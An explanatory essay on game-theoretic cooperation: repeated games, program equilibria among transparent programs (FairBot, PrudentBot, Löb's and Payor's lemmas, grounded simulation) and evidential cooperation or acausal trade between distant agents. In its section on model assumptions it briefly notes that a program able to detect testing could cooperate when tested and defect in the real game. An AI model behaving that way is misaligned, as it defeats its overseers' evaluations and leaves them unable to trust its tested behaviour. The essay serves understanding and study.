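Repeated games also show that too much forgiveness can end cooperation. In *Open Thread 356*, a reader describes simulations in which programs evolve and sometimes make mistakes. Tit-for-tat does well at first, but more forgiving versions then displace it because they don't get stuck punishing each other for an accident. The population grows more forgiving until defectors can thrive in it. Cooperation then collapses, and the cycle begins again.

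A strategy called *win-stay, lose-shift* can break the cycle. It repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Defecting against a cooperator counts as a good result, so the strategy keeps defecting as long as its opponent keeps cooperating. With some payoffs, it needs a slight modification to withstand constant defectors, and another reader notes that the latest research is more complicated still. But according to the first reader, exploiting overly cooperative agents keeps cooperation stable, because it stops them from becoming common enough for defectors to return.

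## Can agents that read each other's reasoning cooperate safely?

Conditional cooperators need to recognise one another, and in the models above they sometimes make mistakes. Game theorists have also studied the case in which each player can see exactly how the other decides. In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program to play for her. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the payoffs of the standard game. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares such programs to companies that can read each other's bylaws.

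Column's program reads the code of Row's program, so Row's choice of program may change how Column's program responds. This can give even a causal decision theorist a reason to submit a cooperative program.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz used it in 2004 when he introduced program equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. CliqueBot is also safe, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

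Tennenholtz showed that comparing code in this way can also support any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as no player gets less than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. These outcomes include mutual defection. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium, so making the code visible allows cooperation but does not guarantee it.

CliqueBot is brittle because it compares text instead of behaviour. If one player adds a comment to the code, or writes the same program in Python instead of C++, the two versions defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues liken a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of acceptable partners would help a little, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs to include.

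A program could instead run the other player's program and copy its choice. This works against a program that always defects, but not against another program of the same kind. Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's again, and so on without end, so neither program ever reaches a choice.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, rather than running that program. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, Peano arithmetic can also express statements about what a program will do and what is provable.

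A FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other agent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even though neither has an instruction to go first, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do. None gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first, and most expected both proof searches to fail.

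The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ S to mean that Peano arithmetic proves the statement S, and □S for the statement "there is a proof of S". Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ □S → S, then ⊢ S.

In words, if the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. This severely limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. For example, if the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

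For FairBot, the theorem is useful rather than limiting. Suppose two players, Row and Column, have written different versions of FairBot. Let A be the statement "Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's" and B be the statement "Column's FairBot cooperates with Row's".

1. ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, and this follows from their code.
2. ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
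3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate can be turned into a proof about each.
4. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. ⊢ A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

There is therefore a proof that each FairBot cooperates. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both players get 3. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs need not even use the same axioms, provided their systems share enough of the reasoning above.

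Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate, so whenever FairBot cooperates, the other program does too. A player facing FairBot can get a payoff of 3 by submitting a program that provably cooperates with it, but a program that defects gets at most 1.

Critch thinks that this challenges causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. A program that printed "defect" would not be FairBot, and the FairBot in the other room would have defected against it. This is true even though neither answer affects the other, which may make printing "defect" seem the better choice. A causal decision theorist can accept all this and reply that the players made their choices when they submitted the programs.

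### A trusting default can backfire

A program that cooperates by default does not necessarily achieve more cooperation than FairBot, which defects if it finds no proof that the other program will cooperate. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") searches for a proof that the other program will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. Yet two CupodBots defect against each other. The five-line argument also works with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of mutual defection.

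CupodBot does even worse against FairBot. The outcome of this match was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved it for a specific proof system and checked the result by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Their system treats the names of the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. CupodBot is FairBot with the two actions swapped, so when they meet, their proof searches must both succeed or both fail.

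If both searches succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because FairBot never cooperates with a defector. So both searches fail. FairBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. A procedure that cooperates by default can therefore lose to a more demanding one, and it can even fail to cooperate with its own copy.

### PrudentBot

FairBot has one weakness from its owner's point of view. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have had 5. PrudentBot corrects this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates:

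- a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

In its second proof, PrudentBot is also allowed to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption against FairBot, for example. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming consistency, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. Without this assumption, PrudentBot could not cooperate even with a copy of itself.

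These are Row's payoffs for each pair of programs.

| Row submits | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot has to check how the other program treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that any program of this logical type needs such a check to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Both opponents would provably cooperate with the program, so it cannot tell them apart by checking only how they treat it.

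Defecting against a program that always cooperates need not be ungrateful, as Barasz and colleagues illustrate with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a larger outbreak, but she knows that it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, but nobody would think she owed it to the virus to cooperate by going out. The case would be different if the virus could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly.

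Exploiting unconditional cooperators can also keep defectors from spreading, as in repeated games. Suppose everyone submits either FairBot or CooperateBot, and let d be the share who submit FairBot. They all cooperate and get 3. A newcomer who always defects gets 1 from each FairBot and 5 from each CooperateBot, an average of 5 − 4d. The newcomer does better than the others if fewer than half are FairBots. FairBot and CooperateBot do equally well until a defector arrives, so nothing keeps the share of FairBots above half unless programs like PrudentBot lower CooperateBot's score by defecting against it.

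If others can see that an agent will always cooperate, they have no reason to cooperate themselves, whereas a player who faces FairBot or PrudentBot can get a payoff of 3 only by cooperating. The case for adopting a cooperative procedure is therefore strongest when others can see that the cooperation is conditional.

Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues support this. Eight programs competed, and successful ones became more common. The programs included a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs, but not PrudentBot. Every population they started at random ended in full cooperation. In most of them, FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a third program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with CooperateBot. But FairBot was the only program needed in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submitted it at least one time in nine.

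### Provers with limited resources

The original FairBot could search for a proof forever, so it is not a real program. Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters and asked whether two such programs still cooperate. Löb's theorem does not settle this, because a proof of cooperation might exist but be too long for either program to find.

Critch proved a version of the theorem that takes length into account. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and let □ₙ mean "there is a proof of at most n characters". Roughly,

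if ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then ⊢ for all k above some threshold, p(k),

provided that f(k), the permitted length, grows fast enough. It works because the proof about a particular k needs to be only slightly longer than the proof about k in general. It has to mention k, but writing down a million takes only seven digits. As k increases, the limit soon outgrows the proof, so FairBots with a high enough limit find it and cooperate.

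The result also covers programs that are not copies of each other. Critch considers any two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will cooperate, and that search longer when the other's code is longer. Two such programs cooperate if both their search limits are high enough. Critch doesn't work out how high that is, and searching every possible proof up to such a limit would take an impractically long time. Duclaux and colleagues determine what such programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

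PrudentBot's proof search is harder to limit. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search will fail. With a limit of k, this amounts to proving that the system cannot derive a contradiction in about k characters. Such a proof always exists, but nobody knows whether it fits within the same limit, so PrudentBot might need a higher limit for its second check.

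The same gap can affect FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. The program cooperates with FairBot only because this search fails. If FairBot cannot prove within its own limit that the search fails, it defects and so exploits a program that cooperates with it.

### A shorter proof for groups

A lemma by James Payor leads to cooperation without Löb's theorem. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies it to a group of any size. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each member cooperates if it can prove that □x → x, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. Payor's lemma is:

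If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not it is provable.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). A proof of x can be extended, using line 1, into a proof of □x → x.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption about how the members behave.
4. ⊢ □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x). Line 4 has a proof, and the system can verify it.
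6. ⊢ x. This follows from lines 5 and 3.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy". Line 4 of the lemma's proof shows that the group is trustworthy, line 5 that this is verifiable, and line 6 that the group cooperates. A proof from scratch using Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines. The shorter proof could matter to provers with limited resources, though the discussion under the original post contains only a conjecture about them.

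One reader of the post pointed out that the members would also cooperate if they could prove that there is no proof of x, because in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. That seems a poor reason to cooperate. The reply was that the members can never prove this, because they could then use the lemma to prove x, and their system would contradict itself.

Another commenter had a deeper reservation about proofs that use Löb's theorem. These proofs show that a belief in cooperation makes itself true, whereas the commenter wanted agents who see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it. FairBot doesn't choose this way, because it never compares the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection. Its success shows that transparent programs can cooperate, but it doesn't model the reasoning that Hofstadter or the supporters of functional decision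 theory recommend to Row.

### Simulations that stop at random

It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about how a large neural network will behave. An agent can instead simulate the other program, which only requires being able to run it, but two programs that simulate each other can go on for ever. In 2019, Oesterheld found a simple way to prevent this. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a small probability ε without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice.

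When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one stops and cooperates. The program simulating it copies this choice, as does each program before that, so both players get 3. If ε is 0.05, this takes about 20 runs on average.

In the standard game, ε must be at most 1/3 to give the other player no reason to defect. Suppose Column's program defects with a small probability q. Column gains 2 points whenever it defects against a cooperator. But Row's program now defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and Column loses 3 points each time it does. Defecting is not worthwhile if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 because a lone defector gets 4 points in its version of the game instead of 5.

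Unlike the original FairBot, this program can be exploited slightly. With ε at 0.05, it averages 0.95 against a constant defector, who averages 1.2. In return, it scores 3 against every program like itself. The wider proposal involves the same trade-off, and here the player who submits the program can decide in advance how much exploitation to risk by setting ε.

Oesterheld also shows that programs built on different principles can cooperate. The original FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the grounded one will, and the grounded one either copies FairBot or cooperates anyway. If there were a proof that the grounded program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and so would the grounded program. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both cooperate. The grounded program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot needs a small change to accept partners that defect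 against DefectBot with high probability instead of always. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

With three players, grounded simulation may never end. If each program simulates both of the others 95 per cent of the time, every run starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the chance that the process ever ends is only about 5 per cent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by having each program draw a random number of steps and then simulate the others with fewer steps remaining, so the process must end.

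If such programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit her to. Without a shared source, they can't reach some cooperative outcomes. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead run off with 14, though only the first two in line can succeed. To punish the first pirate for this, both of the others must hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. If only one does, the first pirate still gets 14.

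With shared random numbers, the two honest pirates notice the theft in the same simulations and hire lawyers together. Without shared random numbers, one may notice the theft when the other doesn't, and the punishment fails too often to deter the thief. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that learn about one another only through simulation can sustain full cooperation in this second case, apart from programs that might run forever as a threat. Members of larger groups therefore have to respond together to a defector as well as recognise one.

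### Why no program is best against all others

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every program in the table above, but no program does best against all possible opponents, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. More generally, an opponent that reads a program's code can reward or punish any feature of that program, including the decision theory it follows.

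CooperateBot can score higher than FairBot and PrudentBot even against an opponent that responds only to provable behaviour. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program would cooperate with DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and they get 1. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets 3.

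TrollBot and PrudentBot both check whether a program cooperates with DefectBot, but they reward opposite behavior, so no program can get both to cooperate. Suppose a share s of Row's opponents are PrudentBots and a share w are TrollBots. If she submits PrudentBot, she averages 3s + w. If she submits a program that cooperates only with DefectBot, PrudentBots defect against her but TrollBots cooperate, and she averages s + 5w. PrudentBot is the better choice only if PrudentBots are more than twice as common as TrollBots.

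Barasz and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If two programs of their logical type behave differently against some program of that type, there is another program of that type that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Some opponents are also too slow or complicated for a given program to predict. A cautious variant of FairBot can require such elaborate reasoning that a program with simpler reasoning fails to cooperate with it, unless that program also cooperates with DefectBot.

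They don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice. Many agents have reasons to care whether a partner will cooperate with them, but few have any reason to reward kindness to defectors. Duclaux and colleagues added two hostile programs to their simulations. One cooperated with everyone except their limited FairBot, and the other with everyone except CupodBot. The additions made little difference, and 97.5 per cent of the random starting points still led to full cooperation. This suggests that conditional cooperation can survive a few such opponents, but it doesn't rule out a world in which they are common.

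### What these models assume

In program games, each player knows exactly which procedure will act for the other, but real agents can show one procedure and follow another. Barasz and colleagues stress how artificial the reliable exchange of code is, and they think people's ability to read each other resembles it only slightly. Testing an agent's behaviour is a weaker substitute, because a program that can detect when it is being tested can cooperate then and defect in the real game.

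The proof-based programs also rely on certainty, whereas in ordinary life Row might think only that Column will probably cooperate. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that Löb's theorem has no simple counterpart for probabilities. Row can be confident that her opinion about a statement S is accurate without thinking S likely, for example if she is confident that S is false. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* explores whether Payor's lemma might work better with probabilities. The programs also have only one cooperative outcome to aim at, so they need no way to choose among several good outcomes.

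Duclaux and colleagues relax the assumption of perfect information. Each of their programs receives only a set of probabilities about which program it is facing, which makes it more like Gauthier's partly readable agents. It cooperates if it is confident enough that it would cooperate with the other program under full information. Even FairBot can then be exploited, because it may assign a high probability to the wrong program.

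Transparency here means the share of uncertainty about the other program that the evidence removes. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and received evidence about behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was only 0.14 when programs required 50 per cent confidence, but full transparency was necessary when they required certainty. These figures depend on the eight programs and on payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator.

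If each player can always change what their program does without changing what the other player's program observes, reading code gives them no new way to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that equilibria in which each player submits a definite program then have the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. The theorem assumes that each player chooses a program independently of the other, so it doesn't apply to players who expect to choose alike because they reason in the same way.

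## Can agents who never meet cooperate?

Agents in distant galaxies can't read each other's code, as some programs can, or even be sure that the other exists. Oesterheld argues that superrationality matters most for agents in this position. On Earth, people usually have plenty of evidence about how others behave, so a person learns little about them from her own choice. But her choice is almost the only evidence she has about how the inhabitants of distant galaxies behave.

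Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, and Treutlein (2023) built a mathematical model of it in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

### From one choice to billions

The argument begins with the claim from physics that the universe is probably vast, perhaps infinite. It therefore probably contains many intelligent beings who will never be in contact. Some of them will think about puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma much as people on Earth do. They will want different things, and some will care about what happens in places they can never visit. Each will sometimes be able to do a great deal for someone else's values while giving up little by her own.

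Suppose Row cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left in her region. She can use her remaining resources to do 1 unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents who value art and discovery. An art lover elsewhere lives in a world full of art, but also full of suffering that the art lover could easily relieve. If the two think alike, Row's decision to help is evidence that the art lover helps too. If so, suffering falls by far more than Row could have achieved at home.

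A large number of agents can make up for weak links between their decisions. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, each of twenty players can either give every other player $2 or take $5. They get $38 each if all of them give and $5 each if none do. Suppose the probability that each other player gives is higher by c if Row gives. By giving, she gains 19 × $2 × c, or $38c, on average and forgoes $5, so she should give if c is above about 13 percentage points. With 1,001 players, c need only exceed 0.25 percentage points.

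Oesterheld imagines that 99.99 per cent of agents choose independently of us, and that our cooperation makes each of the rest only 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. If the rest number a billion, we should still expect 10 million more cooperators. The independent agents may benefit without cooperating, but this doesn't reduce what the 10 million contribute.

The agents Row helps need not be the ones who help her. Imagine a long line of players who don't know their places in it. Each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2 for herself. Row can't help the player before her, but that player faces the same decision. If they choose alike, Row ends up with $5 by giving and $2 by keeping. By the same reasoning, a powerful civilisation that discovers a weak one may have reason to spare it, if even more powerful civilisations are likely to reason the same way. Ordinary reciprocity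 would not protect the weak civilisation, because it has nothing to offer in return.

### Why it helps not to know

Oesterheld shows how information can destroy this kind of cooperation. Row, one of 20 players, has written "C" for "cooperate" on a postcard to Hofstadter. At the post office, a worker who has predicted these games almost perfectly tells her that 18of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she crosses out the C. But the worker has told all the players something similar, and nearly all of them have reasoned as she did. They would have defected even if he had predicted that everyone would cooperate. Although each player could use the information, they would all have done better if none of them had received it.

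The same thing happens if the players in the line learn their places. The first has no one before her, so she keeps her $2. The second foresees this and keeps hers too, and so on.

An updateless agent can escape the trap by following the policy she would have chosen before hearing the news, though this can leave her worse off once she has heard it. Suppose two agents will each control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, with equal probability. One values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each can keep one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. If both always give the cake to whoever likes it more, each expects 2.2, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own. But if both machines turn out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing. He has to follow the plan anyway, because neither agent could have relied on it if he would abandon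 it at that point.

Row does better if she doesn't know what distant agents will do, but she needs to know something about what they want to be able to help them.

### What Oesterheld recommends

Oesterheld lists what must be true of an agent before it makes sense to include her in the cooperation. She must care about more than her own actions and experiences. She must also care about regions other than her own. Someone must be able to find out what she values and have the means to promote it. The exchange must also leave the participants better off. A person who cares only about her own village fails the second condition, because nobody in another galaxy can do anything for her.

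The ideal policy is to promote a weighted sum of all the cooperators' values, with no extra weight for one's own. Nobody knows what that sum contains, so Oesterheld's practical advice is modest. He says people should favour concerns that many kinds of agent are likely to share, such as welfare, over loyalty to a particular nation. Campaigners on opposite sides of an evenly divided issue cancel out each other's efforts, so they should spend the money on something they both want instead. He also recommends encouraging moral reflection and ordinary cooperation. Finally, he wants future AI systems to reason well about decision theory, because better-informed successors can work out the details.

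There is no benefit in pretending to cooperate, since no distant partner is watching. Half-hearted help is evidence only that others are half-hearted too.

### Who pays and who benefits?

A large universe does not by itself make up for weak correlations. If each cooperator helps one stranger, a larger universe contains more helpers but also more people for them to help. Suppose each player can give a random stranger 5 or keep 2, and Row cares only about what she receives. If her giving raises the probability that each other player gives by c, she can expect to receive 5c more, however many players there are. She forgoes 2 by giving, so she benefits only if c exceeds 0.4.

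The result changes if Row cares about her cause wherever it is pursued. Suppose m other players share her cause, m favour a different one, and each player can produce 2 for their own cause or 5 for the other. If Row cooperates, her cause loses the 2 she would have produced. It loses another 2cm because some who share it also cooperate, and it gains 5cm from the other side. The net gain is 3cm − 2, which is 2,998 if c is one in a million and m is a billion.

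The survival game described earlier, with its 1 per cent risk to a cooperator and 2 per cent risk to a defector's partner, can be generalised to pairs of strangers playing all over the universe. Each player now has a separate value of K, how much they value another's survival, and of C, how strongly their choice is correlated with the other player's. E is an average over all players.

1. If Row cooperates, the share of players who cooperate rises by E[C].
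2. Their partners are a cross-section of everyone, and each avoids a 2 per cent risk. This is worth 2% × E[C] × E[K] to Row.
3. The extra cooperators each accept a 1 per cent risk. They are the players most correlated with Row, so this costs her 1% × E[C × K].

She should therefore cooperate if

2 × E[C] × E[K] > E[C × K].

If every correlation were ten times weaker, both sides would shrink by the same factor and the answer would not change. The answer depends on whether the players most correlated with Row are also the ones she cares about most.

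If she is impartial and K is the same for everyone, the condition always holds, however weak the correlations. If she is selfish and cares only about a tiny group of near-copies, who always choose as she does, then E[K] and E[C × K] both equal that group's share of the population. The condition reduces to E[C] > 0.5, the threshold for correlation alone in a single game, so a larger universe doesn't give a selfish player any more reason to cooperate.

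Most people fall in between. Suppose a tenth of the players resemble Row, with C = 0.1 and K = 1, and the rest have C = 0.001 and K = 0.1. The left side is then about 0.004 and the right side about 0.010, so she defects. If she cared more about the rest, with K = 0.6, the left side would rise to about 0.014 and the right side to only 0.011, and she would cooperate.

Being impartial in this sense does not require kindness. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, also qualifies.

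### Trading with someone you have never met

*Acausal Trade* describes a different mechanism, in which two agents benefit by each predicting what the other wants and doing it. They need no contact, or even direct evidence that the other exists. One civilisation might protect animals because it predicts that another wants this and will make art for it in return. The two may think quite differently, but their choices are linked because each works out whether the other would keep its side of the bargain and acts accordingly.

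This kind of trade requires detailed predictions about a particular partner. Treutlein thinks only superhuman AI systems are likely to manage it, whereas humans might be able to cooperate through similarity. But he sees no difference in principle between the two approaches. To judge what a similar mind would do in a different situation, Row has to work out what that mind concludes about minds like hers, and a trader does much the same.

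Cruder predictions may be enough for impartial agents to cooperate. Suppose Column can tell only that Row is the sort of person who overthinks things. If Row's cooperation is evidence that such people tend to cooperate, and Column's beliefs about them are accurate on average, then her cooperation is also evidence that he expects more cooperation from all of them. The gains and losses then spread over the whole group, and a condition like the one above applies within it. But the group shrinks as Column learns more about Row.

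Doubt about whether partners exist reduces trade twice, because each agent gives less and is less likely to get anything back. Treutlein credits this observation, the "double decrease", to Stuart Armstrong. Suppose each of two agents can raise the other's payoff by 1 per unit of help, and an agent that has given x units loses payoff at a rate of x for the next unit. If each is certain that the other exists, both give 1 unit, lose ½ by giving it, and gain ½ overall. If each thinks the other exists only with probability q, it is worth giving only q units. Each then loses q²/2 by giving and receives q units with probability q, so its expected net gain is q²/2.

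| Probability that the partner exists | Help each gives | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Halving the probability that a partner exists cuts the gain to a quarter, because each agent is less likely to receive help and any partner also gives less. Anything else that makes a return less likely, such as the risk that bargaining breaks down, has the same effect. Treutlein finds that the decline is gentler if the value of resources grows with their logarithm, because the first few resources an agent spends on someone else's values then do a great deal of good.

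An agent loses less when her network is small but certain. If she must help each of n known partners separately, her gain is n/2, which falls only in proportion to n. If one act can help several partners at once, each contribution also becomes less worthwhile as the network shrinks.

Partners for acausal cooperation may not be plentiful. Acausal decision theories may do best by their own standards, but according to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, it doesn't follow that selection favours the agents who use them or that those agents acquire more resources. Some designers may also build their agents to refuse acausal trades.

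### Norms instead of deals

An agent could avoid the search for partners by asking what rule nearly everyone in her position would accept. This proposal, known as *acausal normalcy*, treats one-to-one deals as an inefficient way to cooperate. Simulating another civilisation, which may be simulating one's own, takes an enormous amount of computation, far more than reasoning about what agents in general should do. Like the proofs based on Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma, such reasoning can refer to itself without an infinite regress. A civilisation that follows a widely accepted norm also cooperates with everyone who accepts it, instead of with a single partner.

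The leading candidates are norms about boundaries. Living things have skins or membranes, families have homes, and states have borders. A rule against crossing boundaries without consent makes sense to almost any agent that has a boundary, whereas a rule about following current fashions does not. On this view, moral philosophers have spent centuries on roughly the right problem, and the resulting norms should be the familiar ones of honesty, non-violence and respect for others' consent.

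This fits with Oesterheld's preference for widely shared values and requires much less knowledge of particular strangers. But the list of norms is a conjecture based on evidence from one planet, and a norm can have wide appeal without giving everyone a reason to obey it. A civilisation that believes it is the strongest has little to gain from a rule against invasion, unless it is updateless or suspects that a stronger one exists. The proposal's supporters accept that AI systems would not automatically discover or follow these norms.

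### Are the correlations real?

A sceptic may accept all this but still doubt that her choices are evidence about anyone except near-copies, who mostly share her values and so have little to trade with her. Oesterheld replies that agents with entirely different aims can use the same decision theory. Two people can agree about Newcomb's problem and have different values, so a shared way of deciding can link the choices of agents who have something to trade.

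The correlations might also be negative, so that cooperating here is a sign of defection elsewhere. But in a large group they can't all be strongly negative. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. More generally, we can score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and use covariance to measure how far two choices vary together. Among n agents, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large. This limit doesn't show that the positive correlations are large.

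Many small, independent influences add up to a large one that is nearly certain. Oesterheld illustrates this with a box of a million balls. If each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue ones. The example is a reply to the worry that multiplying a tiny correlation by an enormous population is a trick for making any long shot seem worthwhile.

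The reply assumes that Row's doubts about different agents are independent. If she is unsure whether her choice is evidence about *anyone* who isn't a near-copy, that doubt applies to every distant agent at once, and adding more agents does not average it away. The same is true of doubt about whether such evidence should guide action at all. Treutlein mentions a wager: even someone with little confidence in evidential decision theory may have reason to follow it here, because so much more is at stake if it is right. But this is a bet on a small chance of a large gain, the kind the box of balls was meant to rule out, and someone who is nearly sure of causal decision theory can reasonably decline it.

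Treutlein raises a deeper difficulty in estimating the correlations. Row wants to know what distant agents would do given each of her choices, but they want to know the same about her, and their answer may depend on how she has committed herself to respond. She can't settle the probabilities before choosing, because settling them already involves choosing. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, linked this problem to his doubts that the theory has practical implications for humans. Treutlein responds that people have to form some beliefs about other agents even while the problem remains unsolved.

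### How should they divide the gains?

In Oesterheld's cake problem, three players who think alike but can't communicate may send one another cake. They have infinitely many ways to cooperate, whereas players in the standard game have only one obvious way.

| Player | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Starts with | Starting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 |
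| Second | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 |

Oesterheld favours a compromise that gives everyone equal gains. Here each player could gain about 1.57. But this compromise depends on the units used to measure each player's values. If the second player's values were written as 8 and 2, her share would change even though her preferences would not. Treutlein suggests the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the players' gains and does not depend on units. Under this solution, the players would gain about 1.83, 3.67 and 0.92. Both rules benefit everyone, and reasonable players could choose either.

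Treutlein proves that unless all the players maximise the same weighted sum of their values, they will reach an outcome that could be improved for someone without harming anyone else. He hopes that the Nash bargaining solution is natural enough for distant agents to settle on it independently. But that solution measures gains relative to what would happen if negotiations failed, and agents who never negotiate have no agreed account of what that would be. He also shows that some groups could do better by leaving the general bargain and cooperating among themselves. Whether any stable bargain exists can depend on how the other agents would respond to such a departure.

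One reply is that agents only need to match at a more abstract level. Each could commit to doing her best for the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment, and work out the details for her own situation. This makes the agents' initial choices more alike, but those who later combine the values differently will still lose some of the gains from cooperating. Oesterheld accepts rough fairness, since people reach good bargains every day without a formal theory of bargaining.

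### Can estimates this uncertain guide action?

The large numbers that make weak correlations matter also magnify mistakes. Suppose Row is fairly sure that an act would do 1,000 units of good locally. She also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her choice is evidence about distant agents' choices, in which case the total effect could be anything from 5 billion units of harm to 10 billion units of good. The act's expected value is then between about −500 million and +1 billion units, so the 1,000 local units hardly affect her estimate.

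Defenders answer that ignoring the argument does not remove the problem. If choices here are evidence about choices elsewhere, they remain so even for someone who considers only local effects. An infinite universe also makes outcomes hard for anyone to compare. If infinitely many copies of Row each gain $1, standard arithmetic gives the same infinite total as if each had gained $2, yet the second outcome seems plainly better. Several proposed methods for comparing infinite totals give this result, though none is fully satisfactory. Treutlein avoids the difficulty by assuming a finite number of agents.

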